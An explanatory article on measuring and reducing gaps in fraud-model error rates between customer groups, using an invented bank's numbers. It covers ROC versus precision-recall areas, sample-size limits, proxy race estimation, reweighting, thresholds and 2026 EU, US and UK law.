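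Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, assessed 32 measures. They asked whether the correct probabilities always get the best expected score, and whether the measure is either purely statistical or takes proper account of what errors cost. F1 was the only measure that failed on both counts. For decisions, they recommend net benefit:

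net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of cases and t is the cost-based threshold. At the invented bank, t / (1 − t) is 1/50, so the 8,900 false alarms cancel out 178 of the 745 frauds caught. The model is as useful as one that catches 567 frauds with no false alarms. At the 50% threshold, it is only as useful as one that catches 96 with no false alarms. A bank that is unsure of its costs can plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, as Van Calster and colleagues suggest. They object to choosing a minimum recall or a maximum false positive rate without considering costs. Recall at a fixed false positive rate is still a fair way to compare two models if the rate is close to one the bank would use.

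### Why precision stays low

The bank's 2% threshold flags 9,645 applications, of which 745 are fraudulent, so precision is 7.7%. The reason lies mostly in the number of honest applicants:

precision = recall × prevalence / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

With 99,000 honest applicants, each percentage point in the false positive rate adds 990 false alarms, about as many as there are frauds. A model that caught every fraud but flagged 1% of honest applicants would have a precision of only 50%. The bank's model would have a precision of 48% if 10% of applications were fraudulent and the score cutoff stayed the same, but below 1% if only 0.1% were fraudulent.

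*The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) shows the same effect in a simulation. At one threshold, precision was 87% when 10% of cases were positive and 39% when 1% were, although recall and the false positive rate were unchanged. A drop in precision may therefore mean only that fraud has become rarer.

### Two areas under a curve

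Developers often want to compare models before anyone has chosen a threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it is the AUC. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and developers usually calculate its area as average precision.

At the invented bank, the ROC area is 92% and the average precision is about 0.27. A model that scored cases at random would get an ROC area of 50% and an average precision equal to the prevalence of fraud, 0.01. If fraud were twice as common and the scores stayed the same, the ROC area would still be 92%, but average precision would rise to about 0.38.

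The usual advice is to prefer the precision-recall area when one class is rare. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which includes tests on card fraud, says that the many normal cases can dominate the ROC area. *ESR Essentials*, recommendations from European imaging specialists, calls the ROC area potentially misleading for the same reason. The concern has some merit, since a manager who hears "92%" will not expect 12 false alarms per fraud. Van Calster and colleagues argue, however, that the ROC area measures only how well a model ranks cases, and does so correctly at any prevalence.

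#### The case against the precision-recall area

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, go further and argue that the precision-recall area can favour groups with more fraud. Their first theorem rewrites the two areas in the same terms:

ROC area = 1 − average of (false positive rate)

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of (false positive rate / share of all cases flagged)

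The area under the ROC curve and the area under the precision-recall curve can both be calculated from an average of false positive rates, using each fraud's score in turn as the threshold. The only difference that depends on the model is that the precision-recall area divides each rate by the share of cases flagged at that threshold. This multiplies the rate by 1,000 when the model flags 0.1% of cases, but only by two when it flags half of them. False alarms among the highest scores therefore count for far more in the precision-recall area.

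The second theorem shows the effect of correcting one ranking mistake, where a legitimate case scores just above a fraud with no other case between them. Swapping any such pair raises the ROC area by the same amount, but it raises the precision-recall area by more when the pair is higher in the ranking. If the data contain only one fraud, moving it from second place to first doubles average precision from 0.5 to 1, while moving it from 101st to 100th raises it from 0.0099 to 0.0100.

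The third theorem applies this to groups. A group with little fraud has few high scores if the model is calibrated for it. As that group's fraud rate approaches zero, the correction that most improves the precision-recall area is almost certain to be entirely within the other group. A team that picks models by this measure would tend to favor improvements for the group with more fraud.

McDermott and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which 5% of one group and 1% of the other were positive. In one version, they repeatedly corrected whichever mistake most improved the chosen measure. In another, they shuffled the scores slightly, kept the best of 15 shuffles, and repeated this 25 times. Choosing by precision-recall area favoured the group with more positives in both versions, and in the second the other group's ranking got worse. Choosing by ROC area improved both groups. However,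 each group had only 100 or 200 cases, so the group with the lower rate had only one or two positives.

They also trained boosted trees on four real datasets about income, reoffending, law students and hospital patients, with groups defined by sex or race. The results were mixed where the groups had similar outcome rates. The more the rates differed, the more strongly the precision-recall area favoured the group with the higher rate, with a rank correlation of 0.905 across the eight comparisons. The rates in every real pair of groups differed by much less than the factor of five in the artificial data.

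Applicants over 50 had about twice the fraud rate of younger applicants in the account-opening data, so the effect there would probably be modest. It could be serious for a bank where one group's fraud rate was five times another's.

The researchers also searched more than 1.5 million papers for the usual advice and found it in 424. Of these, 167 gave no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. These counts show that careless citation is common, but not which measure to use.

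McDermott and colleagues recommend the ROC area when missed cases are expensive, when costs are unknown, or when several groups should benefit. They recommend the precision-recall area only when false alarms are very costly and fairness between groups is not at issue. A fraud team that can review only the highest-scored transactions falls between these situations, because its customers belong to different groups. Richardson and colleagues suggest limiting the ROC area to low false positive rates, for example below 10%, which focuses the measure on the highest scores without making it depend on prevalence. Van Calster and colleagues dislike this compromise because such limits are not based on the costs of errors.

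Average precision is still a reasonable way to compare two versions of a model on the same test cases, such as when a bank decides whether to rebalance its training data. But before the bank adopts the version that scores higher, it should compare recall in each group at the threshold it will use.

### Comparing groups

Average precision cannot show which of two groups a model performs worse on if their fraud rates differ. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a toolbox for testing medical models by group, give the same warning about F1 and about the common calibration error computed by sorting predictions into bands. That calibration error is larger in smaller samples even when the model is equally well calibrated. *SubROC* (2025) finds the ROC area more consistent than the precision-recall area for finding subgroups on which a model performs poorly.

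Groups with equal ROC areas can still have different error rates. Sutariya and Petersen trained a model to read chest X-rays and found no significant difference in ROC area between racial groups, but at a single threshold the model labelled sick patients as healthy more often in some groups than in others. To find missed fraud, a bank has to compare the groups' false negative and false positive rates at the threshold it uses. It should not expect to equalise every rate when fraud rates differ between groups.

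#### Differences between small rates

False positive rates in card fraud are often a fraction of a percent, so a large gap can look tiny. If a model flags 0.1% of men's legitimate payments and 0.2% of women's, the difference is 0.1 percentage points. Dividing by the larger rate gives

(0.2% − 0.1%) / 0.2% = 50%

Honest women face twice as many false alarms as honest men. If false alarms were independent, a woman making 500 payments a year would have a 63% chance of at least one, compared with 39% for a man.

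Dividing by the larger rate, which researchers call normalising, gives a result that depends on whether a team uses a rate or its complement (one minus the rate), even though both carry the same information. The table shows this for the invented bank at the 2% threshold.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Difference | Normalised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants flagged | 9.0% | 11.8% | 3 points | 24% |
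| Honest applicants cleared | 91.0% | 88.2% | 3 points | 3% |
| Frauds missed | 26% | 57% | 31 points | 55% |
| Frauds caught | 74% | 43% | 31 points | 42% |
| Fraud among cleared applications | 0.28% | 0.65% | 0.4 points | 56% |
| Honest cases among cleared applications | 99.7% | 99.4% | 0.4 points | 0.4% |

Since the bank wants to know about errors, it should normalise the error rates.

#### An audit of card fraud models

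Kamalaruban, Drage and colleagues (2024) applied such measures to card payments in *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models*. Most of them worked at Featurespace, a fraud-detection company, and the others at the universities of Cambridge and Warwick. They compared men with women in two synthetic datasets, the simulated card data described above and a simulation by IBM. They trained LightGBM models with and without gender as a feature and averaged ten runs of each. They counted any gap above 0.05 as significant, a convention rather than a statistical test.

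The researchers first used one threshold for everyone, set so that the model raised five false alarms for every fraud it caught. The gaps between groups in recall and in the share of fraud value caught were small, even after normalising. The gaps in false positive rate and precision were also small before normalising, but exceeded 0.05 afterwards.

The researchers then gave each gender its own threshold, so that both had the same number of false alarms per fraud caught. When fewer false alarms were allowed, the model caught noticeably more fraud for one gender than for the other. The gap could shrink again at the strictest limits, where the model caught little fraud for either. In the IBM data, at five false alarms per fraud caught, recall differed between the genders with separate thresholds but not with a common one.

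Removing gender from the features did not help, probably because the models could infer it from other columns. Hiding the group column helped in one of Pombal and colleagues' experiments, but the groups in that experiment were artificial.

These findings concern simulated people, so any difference between men and women comes from how the designers set up the simulators. In the IBM data, the fraud rates of the two genders also differ by about 10%. Even if recall and precision were equal for both genders, that difference alone would make their false positive rates differ by about 10%, above the 0.05 threshold. The audit is more useful as an example of how to measure gaps than as evidence of how large they are at real banks.

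Kamalaruban and colleagues also recommend measuring each cardholder's experience over many payments. Two customers with the same number of false alarms may be affected very differently if one was buying groceries and the other a watch.

### How many frauds a group needs

The miss rate of 57% in group B rests on 100 frauds. The usual margin of error, which covers the true rate about 95% of the time, is

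margin = 1.96 × √(m × (1 − m) / n)

where m is the miss rate and n is the number of frauds in the group, not the number of customers.

| Frauds in the group | Margin around a 57% miss rate | Applications needed at 1% fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points | 1,000 |
| 20 | ±22 points | 2,000 |
| 100 | ±10 points | 10,000 |
| 400 | ±5 points | 40,000 |

If the bank keeps a fifth of its applications for testing, the test set has only about 20 frauds from group B, and that group's true miss rate could be anywhere from 35% to 79%. With all 100 frauds, the gap between the groups is 31 points, give or take 10, so it is still detectable. A gap of 8 points would be too small to distinguish from chance.

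The formula is unreliable for very small groups. A model that missed none of ten frauds would get a margin of zero, although it might well miss the next one. Sutariya and Petersen use the Wilson interval, which works better with few cases. For six misses out of ten, it runs from 31% to 83%. When there are no errors, a quick rule sets the upper limit on the error rate at three divided by the number of cases. *Agentic Commerce Bench* uses this rule to report zero false alarms in 80 cases as a rate of at most 3.8%.

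When a measure's uncertainty has no simple formula, as with the share of fraud value caught, a team can use the bootstrap. This method redraws the test cases at random many times, with replacement, and records how much the result varies. The class-weighting paper redraws whole days, because payments on the same day resemble each other. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of an early-warning system, used 5,000 redraws for a group of 42 people whose gender was unknown. Recall in that group was 67%, with an interval from 44% to 88%. This interval is still too narrow because it leaves out the variation from retraining the model.

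Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated when a group is too small for a test to show that it is treated worse. They compare how often the group and everyone else receive an unfavourable decision, using a standard test when all the counts are at least 30 and a Bayesian one when any is smaller. If 30% of the whole population gets the unfavourable result, a group of ten needs at least six such results for the difference to be significant. If 90% does, a group needs at least 35 members, all with the unfavourable result. Roughly the same reasoning applies to missed frauds. At the bank's 50% threshold, which misses about 90% of all fraud, the model could miss all 20 frauds in a group without significant evidence that it treats that group worse.

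Testing many groups increases the risk of finding differences that aren't real. With 20 groups and no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level. Sutariya and Petersen correct for the number of tests, ignore groups below a minimum size, and compare each group with all customers outside it rather than with every other group in turn.

#### What to do with too few frauds

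A bank can pool several test periods, each scored by a model trained only on earlier data. Five periods with 20 group B frauds each would give 100 frauds and a margin of error of 10 points. Pooling averages the results of different versions of the model and may hide a recent change, so the bank should also look at the latest period alone.

The bank can publish the number of frauds and the confidence interval beside every rate. A sensible minimum is 100 frauds in each group for deciding whether one group's miss rate is much higher than another's. Below about 30, a raw count ("six of ten missed") is less misleading than a percentage. A group below the minimum still needs attention, and the bank can merge it with a similar group or audit more of its cases.

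*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), from researchers at Google and elsewhere, shows that if a selection process shaped the data, comparisons between groups may be invalid without assumptions about how that process worked. A bank that never learns the outcomes of the applicants it refused has this problem, and collecting more data on the applicants it accepted does not fix it.

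### When the bank does not record the group

Banks know their customers' ages, but often not their race or ethnicity. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race and also generally bars them from recording it, except for mortgages. Auditors there commonly estimate it from surname and address with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG):

chance of group r ∝ (share of people with this surname who are in r) × (share of r who live in this area)

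If 30% of people with a surname belong to a minority, and an area is home to 0.04% of that minority and 0.01% of everyone else, the formula gives 0.3 × 0.04% = 0.012% for the minority and 0.7 × 0.01% = 0.007% for everyone else. A person with that surname who lives in that area then has a 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.007) = 63% chance of belonging to the minority. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group, which is false when relatives live near each other.

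*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that when an auditor treats such guesses as facts, each group's measured result is a mixture, because the guessed group contains people from other groups. At the invented bank, if the guess puts 20% of group B in A and 5% of group A in B, it is right for 93.5% of applicants. But more than a third of the people it places in B belong to A, and the measured gap in miss rates shrinks from 31 percentage points to about 19.

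This calculation assumes that wrong guesses are random, but often they are not. Xin and colleagues linked North Carolina voters' self-reported race to car insurance premiums by postcode area. Errors in guessed race depended on an area's racial mix and wealth, which also affected premiums. As a result, using guessed race made some gaps between groups look smaller and others larger. Earlier studies of mortgages had also found errors in both directions. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a model that treats guessed groups equally can still treat the true groups unequally.

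Auditors keep using the method because they have few alternatives. US regulators used it in lending cases from 2013, including one against Ally Bank, and draft insurance rules in Colorado provide for it. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn uses it to check the systems that rank job candidates and content. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have reported their race, and they may differ from those who haven't. Attempts to correct for this got the direction of gaps right but not their size.

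LinkedIn therefore keeps probabilities instead of assigning anyone a race. A person with a 63% chance of belonging to a group counts as 0.63 of a member in that group's average. One team holds the probabilities and another holds the model's scores, and encryption lets them combine the two without seeing each other's data. They decrypt only the totals, then delete the individual records. This protects privacy, but the averages still mix people from different groups, because the same person also counts as 0.37 of a member of other groups. A bank using this method would need to check it against a sample of customers who had stated their race.

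Comparing groups is more complicated for fraud than for lending, because the name and address on a fraudulent application usually belong to the victim, or to nobody if the fraudster invented them. The miss rate by surname and area therefore measures how well the bank protects people whose identities fraudsters steal, while the false positive rate measures how it treats honest applicants.

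## Reducing gaps in error rates between groups

Suppose the invented bank has counted enough frauds to be sure that its model misses 57% of the fraud in group B and 26% in group A. It can collect better data on group B, change how much group B's cases count in training, add a fairness rule to the training, or give group B its own threshold. It should try these in that order, because better data can reduce both missed fraud and false alarms, while the other three mostly reduce one by increasing the other. Many teams instead start by deleting the group column, which is simpler.

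### Deleting the group column

If the bank deletes the group column and nothing else in the data reveals the group, the model has to treat a given score the same way in both groups, although the score is weaker evidence in group B. At the 2% threshold, it then flags 9.1% of honest applicants in each group, but it catches only 37 of the 100 frauds in group B, down from 43. The equal false alarm rates depend on the assumption that honest applicants score alike in both groups. In Feedzai's experiments with artificial groups, hiding the column widened the gap in false alarms when fraud was harder to detect in one group.

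Even after a protected attribute is deleted, real data nearly always contain other columns that reveal the group. Suppose five unrelated yes-or-no columns are each true for 70% of one group and 30% of another group of the same size. Guessing the group from one column is right 70% of the time, but guessing from the majority of the five is right 84% of the time. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) tests for this in the Taiwanese credit card data by training a second model to reconstruct a protected attribute from the neutral columns. Deleting the attribute achieves less when the second model can reconstruct it more accurately.

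Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, tested models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. Although the models did not use sensitive attributes, logistic regression approved a disadvantaged ethnic and socioeconomic subgroup at 0.67 times the rate of other applicants. Among people who would have repaid, the subgroup's approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower. A neural network ranked borrowers better, with an AUC of 0.792 against 0.734 for logistic regression, but approved the subgroup at 0.58 times the rate of other applicants.

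A bank that deletes the column from its records as well as from its model also loses the means to measure the gap.

### More labels and better features

More labelled cases help when the model has learned too little about a group. If a check costs £5 in staff time and one in 100 applications from group B is fraudulent, finding one more fraud in that group through random audits costs about £500. Checking flagged applications instead lowers this to about £140, but those labels cover only the kinds of fraud the model already flags.

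At the invented bank, extra labels would barely change the miss rate. The bank has only 27 confirmed frauds in group B, so its estimate of the gap between the average scores of fraudulent and honest applications has a standard error of about 0.19. If the estimate is off by that much in either direction, the model still catches 40 to 43 of the 100 frauds. The estimate is therefore good enough, and the model misses frauds because the score itself is weak. More labels would matter more if the model used thirty features instead of one score. The bank can check whether they would help by training on half of group B's cases and then on all of them. If recall in group B hardly changes, the bank should spend its money on features rather than labels.

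The table compares the effects that better features and the other options would have. It uses the earlier assumption that a missed fraud costs as much as 50 false alarms.

| Option | Group B's frauds missed | Honest applicants in B flagged | Cost of B's errors, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 2% threshold, current features | 57% | 1,172 (11.8%) | 4,040 |
| Group column hidden | 63% | 900 (9.1%) | 4,060 |
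| Same share flagged in both groups | 63% | 930 (9.4%) | 4,050 |
| Own threshold, to match A's miss rate | 25.5% | 3,630 (37%) | 4,900 |
| Features halfway to A's | 38% | 1,130 (11.4%) | 3,050 |
| Features as good as A's | 25.5% | 890 (9.0%) | 2,170 |

Giving group B features as good as group A's would close the gap and reduce false alarms. At £15 per false alarm, this would save about £28,000 per 100,000 applications, or £2.80 for each applicant in group B. That is roughly the most the bank should pay for the extra data if it counts only its own costs. Improving group B's features halfway to group A's level would still achieve a good part of the saving.

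Lenders can look beyond loan history when they assess people with thin credit files. *Cracking the Credit Code*, a report from the International Finance Corporation (IFC), describes scoring models that add behavioural data, transaction data and digital footprints. These data may reveal a person's group as well as their risk, and they may be missing for the same people who have thin files. A bank should therefore check how much a new source raises recall in group B before it looks at overall recall.

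### Reweighting by group and class together

The most common method, from the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, gives each training case the weight

weight = (share of cases in the group × share of cases with the outcome) / share of cases in both

The weights make group and outcome look unrelated. At the invented bank, group B is 10% of applicants, fraud is 1% of applications, and frauds in group B are 0.1% of all applications, so each of those frauds gets a weight of 0.1 × 0.01 / 0.001 = 1. Every other case also gets a weight of 1. The method changes nothing here, because the groups already have the same fraud rate and the gap in error rates comes from weak features.

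Where fraud rates do differ, the weights can do harm. In the earlier bank example, applicants over 50 are a fifth of the total and have twice the fraud rate of the rest (2% against 1%). A fraud in an older person's name gets a weight of 0.6 and one in a younger person's name gets 1.2, so the older victim's case counts half as much in training. If the model can tell the groups apart, it will give an older applicant with a true 3% chance of fraud a score of about 1.8% and let the application through at the 2% threshold, but it will flag a younger applicant whose true chance is 1.7%.

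Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, measured this effect in simulations, motivated by medical models that miss sick patients. Each simulated dataset had 10,000 people in two groups, and between 7% and 13.5% of a group had the condition. Reweighting did the most harm when the smaller group, with 20% of the people, had the higher rate of the condition (13.5% against 10%). It raised that group's miss rate by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. About three quarters of the reduction in the gap between the two groups' miss rates came from missing more cases in the smaller group. The result held for six kinds of model, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

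Small groups suffer most because the formula pulls both groups towards the overall rate, which is close to the larger group's own rate, so the smaller group moves further. These simulations used correct labels and outcomes much more common than fraud. Ionescu and colleagues note that where a bank has recorded too little of one group's fraud, the same weights may partly correct for this.

Results on real loan data look better, though Alcarva's test measured approvals rather than error rates. In that test, reweighting raised the approval ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 1.1 points. If a fifth of the applications were used for testing, the test set contained about 600 defaults, and an AUC estimated from so few has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Comparing models on the same cases is somewhat more precise, but the true loss could be close to zero or twice as large. The data come from one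 lender, which could observe defaults only on loans it had made, and the approval ratio doesn't show whether the additional borrowers repaid. *FairReweighing* (2025) found that reweighting brought the groups' error rates closer on the German credit data while keeping accuracy, but that dataset is too small to support strong conclusions about any group within it.

A bank can choose weights to reach a target miss rate instead of using the standard formula. At the invented bank, counting each fraud in group B about 2.3 times would have the same effect as lowering the group's threshold to match group A's miss rate, if the model can tell who is in group B. It would also raise the same false alarms and make the model's probabilities for that group inaccurate. Blattner and Nelson found that extra weight for minorities did little to make US credit scores more accurate for them, which is consistent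 with the fact that weights don't add information.

Oversampling by group has the same limit, and "group" doesn't always refer to customers. *E-SMOTE* (Urakhova, Chuluunsaikhan and colleagues, 2025) presents a "group-aware" version of SMOTE for fraud detection and reports competitive, balanced results across several classifiers. Its groups are kinds of fraud case (safe, borderline, rare and outlier), defined by how a case sits among its neighbours. The method might help with rare types of fraud, but the results are not evidence about gaps in error rates between groups of customers.

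### Fairness rules in training

A fairness rule changes the training objective. One version selects the model with the lowest loss among those whose miss rates differ between groups by no more than a set amount. Adversarial training adds a second model that predicts each applicant's group from the first model's output, and increases the first model's loss when those predictions are accurate. Both methods need each applicant's group during training, but the trained model can score new applicants without it.

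The choice of what to equalise matters more than the choice of method. An adversary given only the scores pushes the model towards flagging the same share of each group. At the invented bank, the model would then flag fewer applicants in group B, and its miss rate for that group would rise from 57% to 63%. A rule that equalises miss rates does better for victims of fraud in group B, but the cheapest way to meet it is to miss about 28% of fraud in both groups and flag 34% of group B's honest applicants. A separate threshold gives nearly the same result more simply.

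Rules can also equalise groups by making both worse off. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) tested several remedies on simulated approval decisions. In one setting, about 61% of applicants in one group and 19% in the other deserved approval. The table shows the results for a model that keeps learning as cases arrive.

| Remedy | Deserving applicants approved, group with more of them | Deserving applicants approved, other group | Accuracy, respectively |
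|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 80% | 81%, 78% |
| Half weight for the first group, 1.5 for the second | 89% | 82% | 80%, 78% |
| Rule: equal approval rates | 35% | 39% | 50%, 67% |
| Rule: equal error rates | 54% | 52% | 57%, 67% |

Both rules nearly closed the gap, but they made deserving people in each group far less likely to be approved than with no remedy. The hand-chosen weights halved the gap with little harm. A model that learns from a stream of cases may have trouble meeting a rule at every step. The applicants are also artificial, so the size of the damage will not carry over to a bank. The pattern is still a reason to compare each group's rates before and after a remedy, not just the difference between groups.

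In Alcarva's data, adversarial training brought the approval ratio to 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765, about 2.7 points below the unrestricted neural network's. Upstart, a US online lender, describes the method as part of its search for less discriminatory models in *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing*, a page about its own product.

### A separate threshold for each group

A bank can keep the same model and change only group B's threshold. In group A, the 2% threshold corresponds to a score of 1.34 and misses 25.5% of the fraud. To miss the same share in group B, where frauds score only 1 on average, the bank has to lower that group's cutoff from 1.18 to 0.34. It then catches 74 or 75 of the group's 100 frauds instead of 43, but it also flags about 37% of honest applicants, or some 3,600 of 9,900, up from 11.8%.

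With the lower cutoff, the bank stops applicants in group B whose chance of fraud is as low as 0.85%, which is below the group's average. It raises about 77 extra false alarms for each extra fraud it catches, but a missed fraud costs only as much as 50 false alarms. The bank therefore loses about £13,000 per 100,000 applications, not counting any burden the extra checks place on another 2,455 honest applicants.

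Equalizing the miss rates by raising group A's cutoff would cost far more. If the bank raised the cutoff until it missed 57% of fraud in group A as well, another 286 frauds would get through and the bank would be about £114,000 worse off. No customer in group B would benefit.

A small group also makes the threshold unreliable. With 20 frauds from group B in the calibration data, the cutoff that seems to match group A's miss rate has a standard error of about 0.3. Errors of up to that size would put the share of honest applicants flagged anywhere between a quarter and a half. In Feedzai's retraining experiment, the true gap still widened when thresholds equalised false positive rates on the recorded labels.

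Gittlin (2025), in *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation*, argues for setting a separate threshold for each group, and compares this with two kinds of artificial training data, SMOTE and a GAN, on the Taiwanese credit card data. With logistic regression, balanced accuracy was 0.603 at baseline, 0.650 with SMOTE applied to men and women separately, and 0.687 with a threshold for each sex. But the paper doesn't test a single tuned threshold for everyone, and most of the gain probably comes from moving the threshold away from 50%, as with rebalancing, rather than from setting it separately for each sex. There was also little gap to close, since the worse-off sex was only 0.011 below the overall figure.

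The gap between racial groups is larger in the same paper's census income data. Separate thresholds raised logistic regression's balanced accuracy from 0.674 to 0.753 overall, but only from 0.665 to 0.708 for the worst-off group, which fell further behind. With one kind of boosted trees, SMOTE alone gave the worst-off group higher balanced accuracy than separate thresholds did (0.774 against 0.753).

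### Whether fairness costs accuracy

Researchers disagree about the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, partly because they measure different things. Moldovan (2022) compared 12 mitigation methods for credit scoring on five fairness measures, accuracy and the lender's potential profit, and found it difficult to improve fairness while maintaining accuracy and profit. Giang Thi Thu, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *An experimental study on fairness-aware machine learning for credit scoring problems*, found that fairness-aware models balanced accuracy and fairness better than ordinary ones. Alcarva concludes that the trade-off is weaker than people assume. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) cites work on a large UK credit dataset in which machine learning improved predictions without systematically increasing inequality between subgroups.

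The example of the invented bank suggests when each side is right. If the probabilities are correct and the threshold matches the costs, any change to the threshold loses money. Changing group B's threshold to equalize the miss rates would also cut overall accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. If the model is poor for one group because of how the bank trained it, or because nobody tuned the threshold, a remedy can improve both fairness and accuracy. Most published comparisons start from these poorly trained or untuned models, at a 50% threshold, so they understate the losses from improving fairness at a bank whose probabilities and threshold are already right.

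Unchanged accuracy also doesn't show that each group's error rates stayed the same. In Ionescu and colleagues' simulations, one group's miss rate rose 6 points without changing accuracy, because the group was small and fewer false alarms offset the extra misses. Using a separate threshold for each group doesn't change how well a model ranks cases within each group, so a team that reports only within-group AUCs will see no harm from the remedy, even when it triples the false alarms.

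### What the law allows

As of December 2026, the law in the EU, the US and the UK restricts checking for a gap in error rates between groups less than it restricts closing the gap by treating the groups differently.

#### European Union

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists the uses of AI that count as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except systems that detect financial fraud. The invented bank's fraud model falls under the exception, but a model that also decided how much credit an applicant gets would not.

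The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left that list unchanged but postponed the duties for such systems to 2 December 2027. These duties include taking steps to detect, prevent and correct bias. A scoring system already in use by that date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

The amendment also widened the right to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion or health, to look for bias. Age and sex are ordinary personal data under EU law. Article 4a lets companies use sensitive data this way for high-risk systems and for other AI systems, such as fraud models, where bias could lead to unlawful discrimination. They may do so only when it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The company must restrict access to the data, not pass them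 to anyone else, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. An outside auditor could therefore not receive a copy, and a bank that wanted to repeat the check a year later might have to collect the data again. The article does not require this check for fraud models.

The AI Act does not settle whether a bank may set different thresholds for different groups. Separate EU directives forbid discrimination by race and by sex in services offered to the public. The ban covers rules that appear neutral but put one group at a particular disadvantage without good justification.

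#### United States

US lending law has changed sharply since 2025. From 1977, the text of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, referred to an "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be discriminatory because of its results, an idea lawyers call disparate impact. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to remove the idea from their rules, according to the NCLC, a consumer-law group that opposes the change. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule that removed the effects test, and it denied that the Act recognises disparate impact (*12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule took effect on 21 July 2026 (CFPB, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026).

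A lender therefore no longer breaks Regulation B just because its model refuses more good applicants from one group. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* still forbids lenders from using neutral criteria as a stand-in for a protected characteristic in order to help or harm a group.

The same text rules out separate thresholds by race or sex, because a creditor may not consider either "in any aspect of a credit transaction". That wording seems to cover a fraud check on an application for a credit line. A statistically sound scoring system may use age, but it must treat applicants aged 62 or over at least as favourably as younger ones. If group B consisted of such applicants, the stricter cutoff in the example would probably be unlawful for credit decisions. The 2026 rule also no longer lets lenders use race, colour, national origin or sex as criteria for special-purpose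 credit programmes, which they had set up for disadvantaged groups.

Other laws still recognise disparate impact. KPMG (2026) reports that, according to the CFPB, state laws and the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, have not changed. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules. New Jersey adopted a detailed regulation in December 2025. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports the lenders' complaint that the regulation makes a business prove no less discriminatory method existed, and so pushes them towards race-based decisions that federal law forbids. The association sued in September, and no judge had ruled at that point.

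The federal rule is also being challenged in court. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announces a suit that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group filed on 29 October. Rouzer's organisation, the NCLC, represents the plaintiffs. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes the suit as the second challenge.

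A lender that works across several states may thus have to look for a fairer model without using race or sex in any decision. Using better features is the easiest way to meet both demands. Reweighting and adversarial training use group membership only to build the model, so it stays out of individual decisions, but it is less clear whether "any aspect" of a transaction includes training.

#### United Kingdom

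Under the Equality Act 2010, setting a stricter threshold for customers because of their race or sex would be direct discrimination, which a bank cannot defend by pointing to its costs. A model that never uses race but puts one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage may be indirect discrimination, unless the bank can show that the model is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Preventing fraud is plainly a legitimate aim, so a dispute would probably depend on whether the bank could have caught the same fraud with a smaller gap in error rates. Having tested the alternatives would give the bank evidence on that point.

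The Act lets financial firms use age, but any risk assessment they make with it must be based on relevant information from a source they can reasonably rely on. The Data Protection Act 2018 allows firms to process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equal treatment, provided they do not use the data to make decisions about particular people. A British bank can therefore measure whether its model misses more fraud in one ethnic group, but it can't use the same records to set a customer's threshold.

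## What audits of welfare and tax fraud models found

Banks seldom let outsiders test their fraud models, so the fullest evidence from real use comes from governments. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports has examined welfare models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam, researchers have studied how the US tax authority chooses whom to audit, and Britain's benefits department has published an analysis of its own model. Such audits are rare even among public bodies. France's social security agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never checked its model for bias.

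### What a false alarm costs a claimant

When a bank wrongly stops a card payment, the customer can usually confirm it or pay another way, but people on welfare cannot take their claim to another city hall. Amsterdam's investigators could ask welfare recipients for bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit their homes. Inspectors in Rotterdam reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Lighthouse Reports found that small errors there had led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands or the end of benefits.

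A false alarm in welfare or tax fraud detection does so much harm that a threshold set by weighing the harm from each type of error should be far higher for starting an investigation than for stopping a card payment.

### Rotterdam's model and the people in its training data

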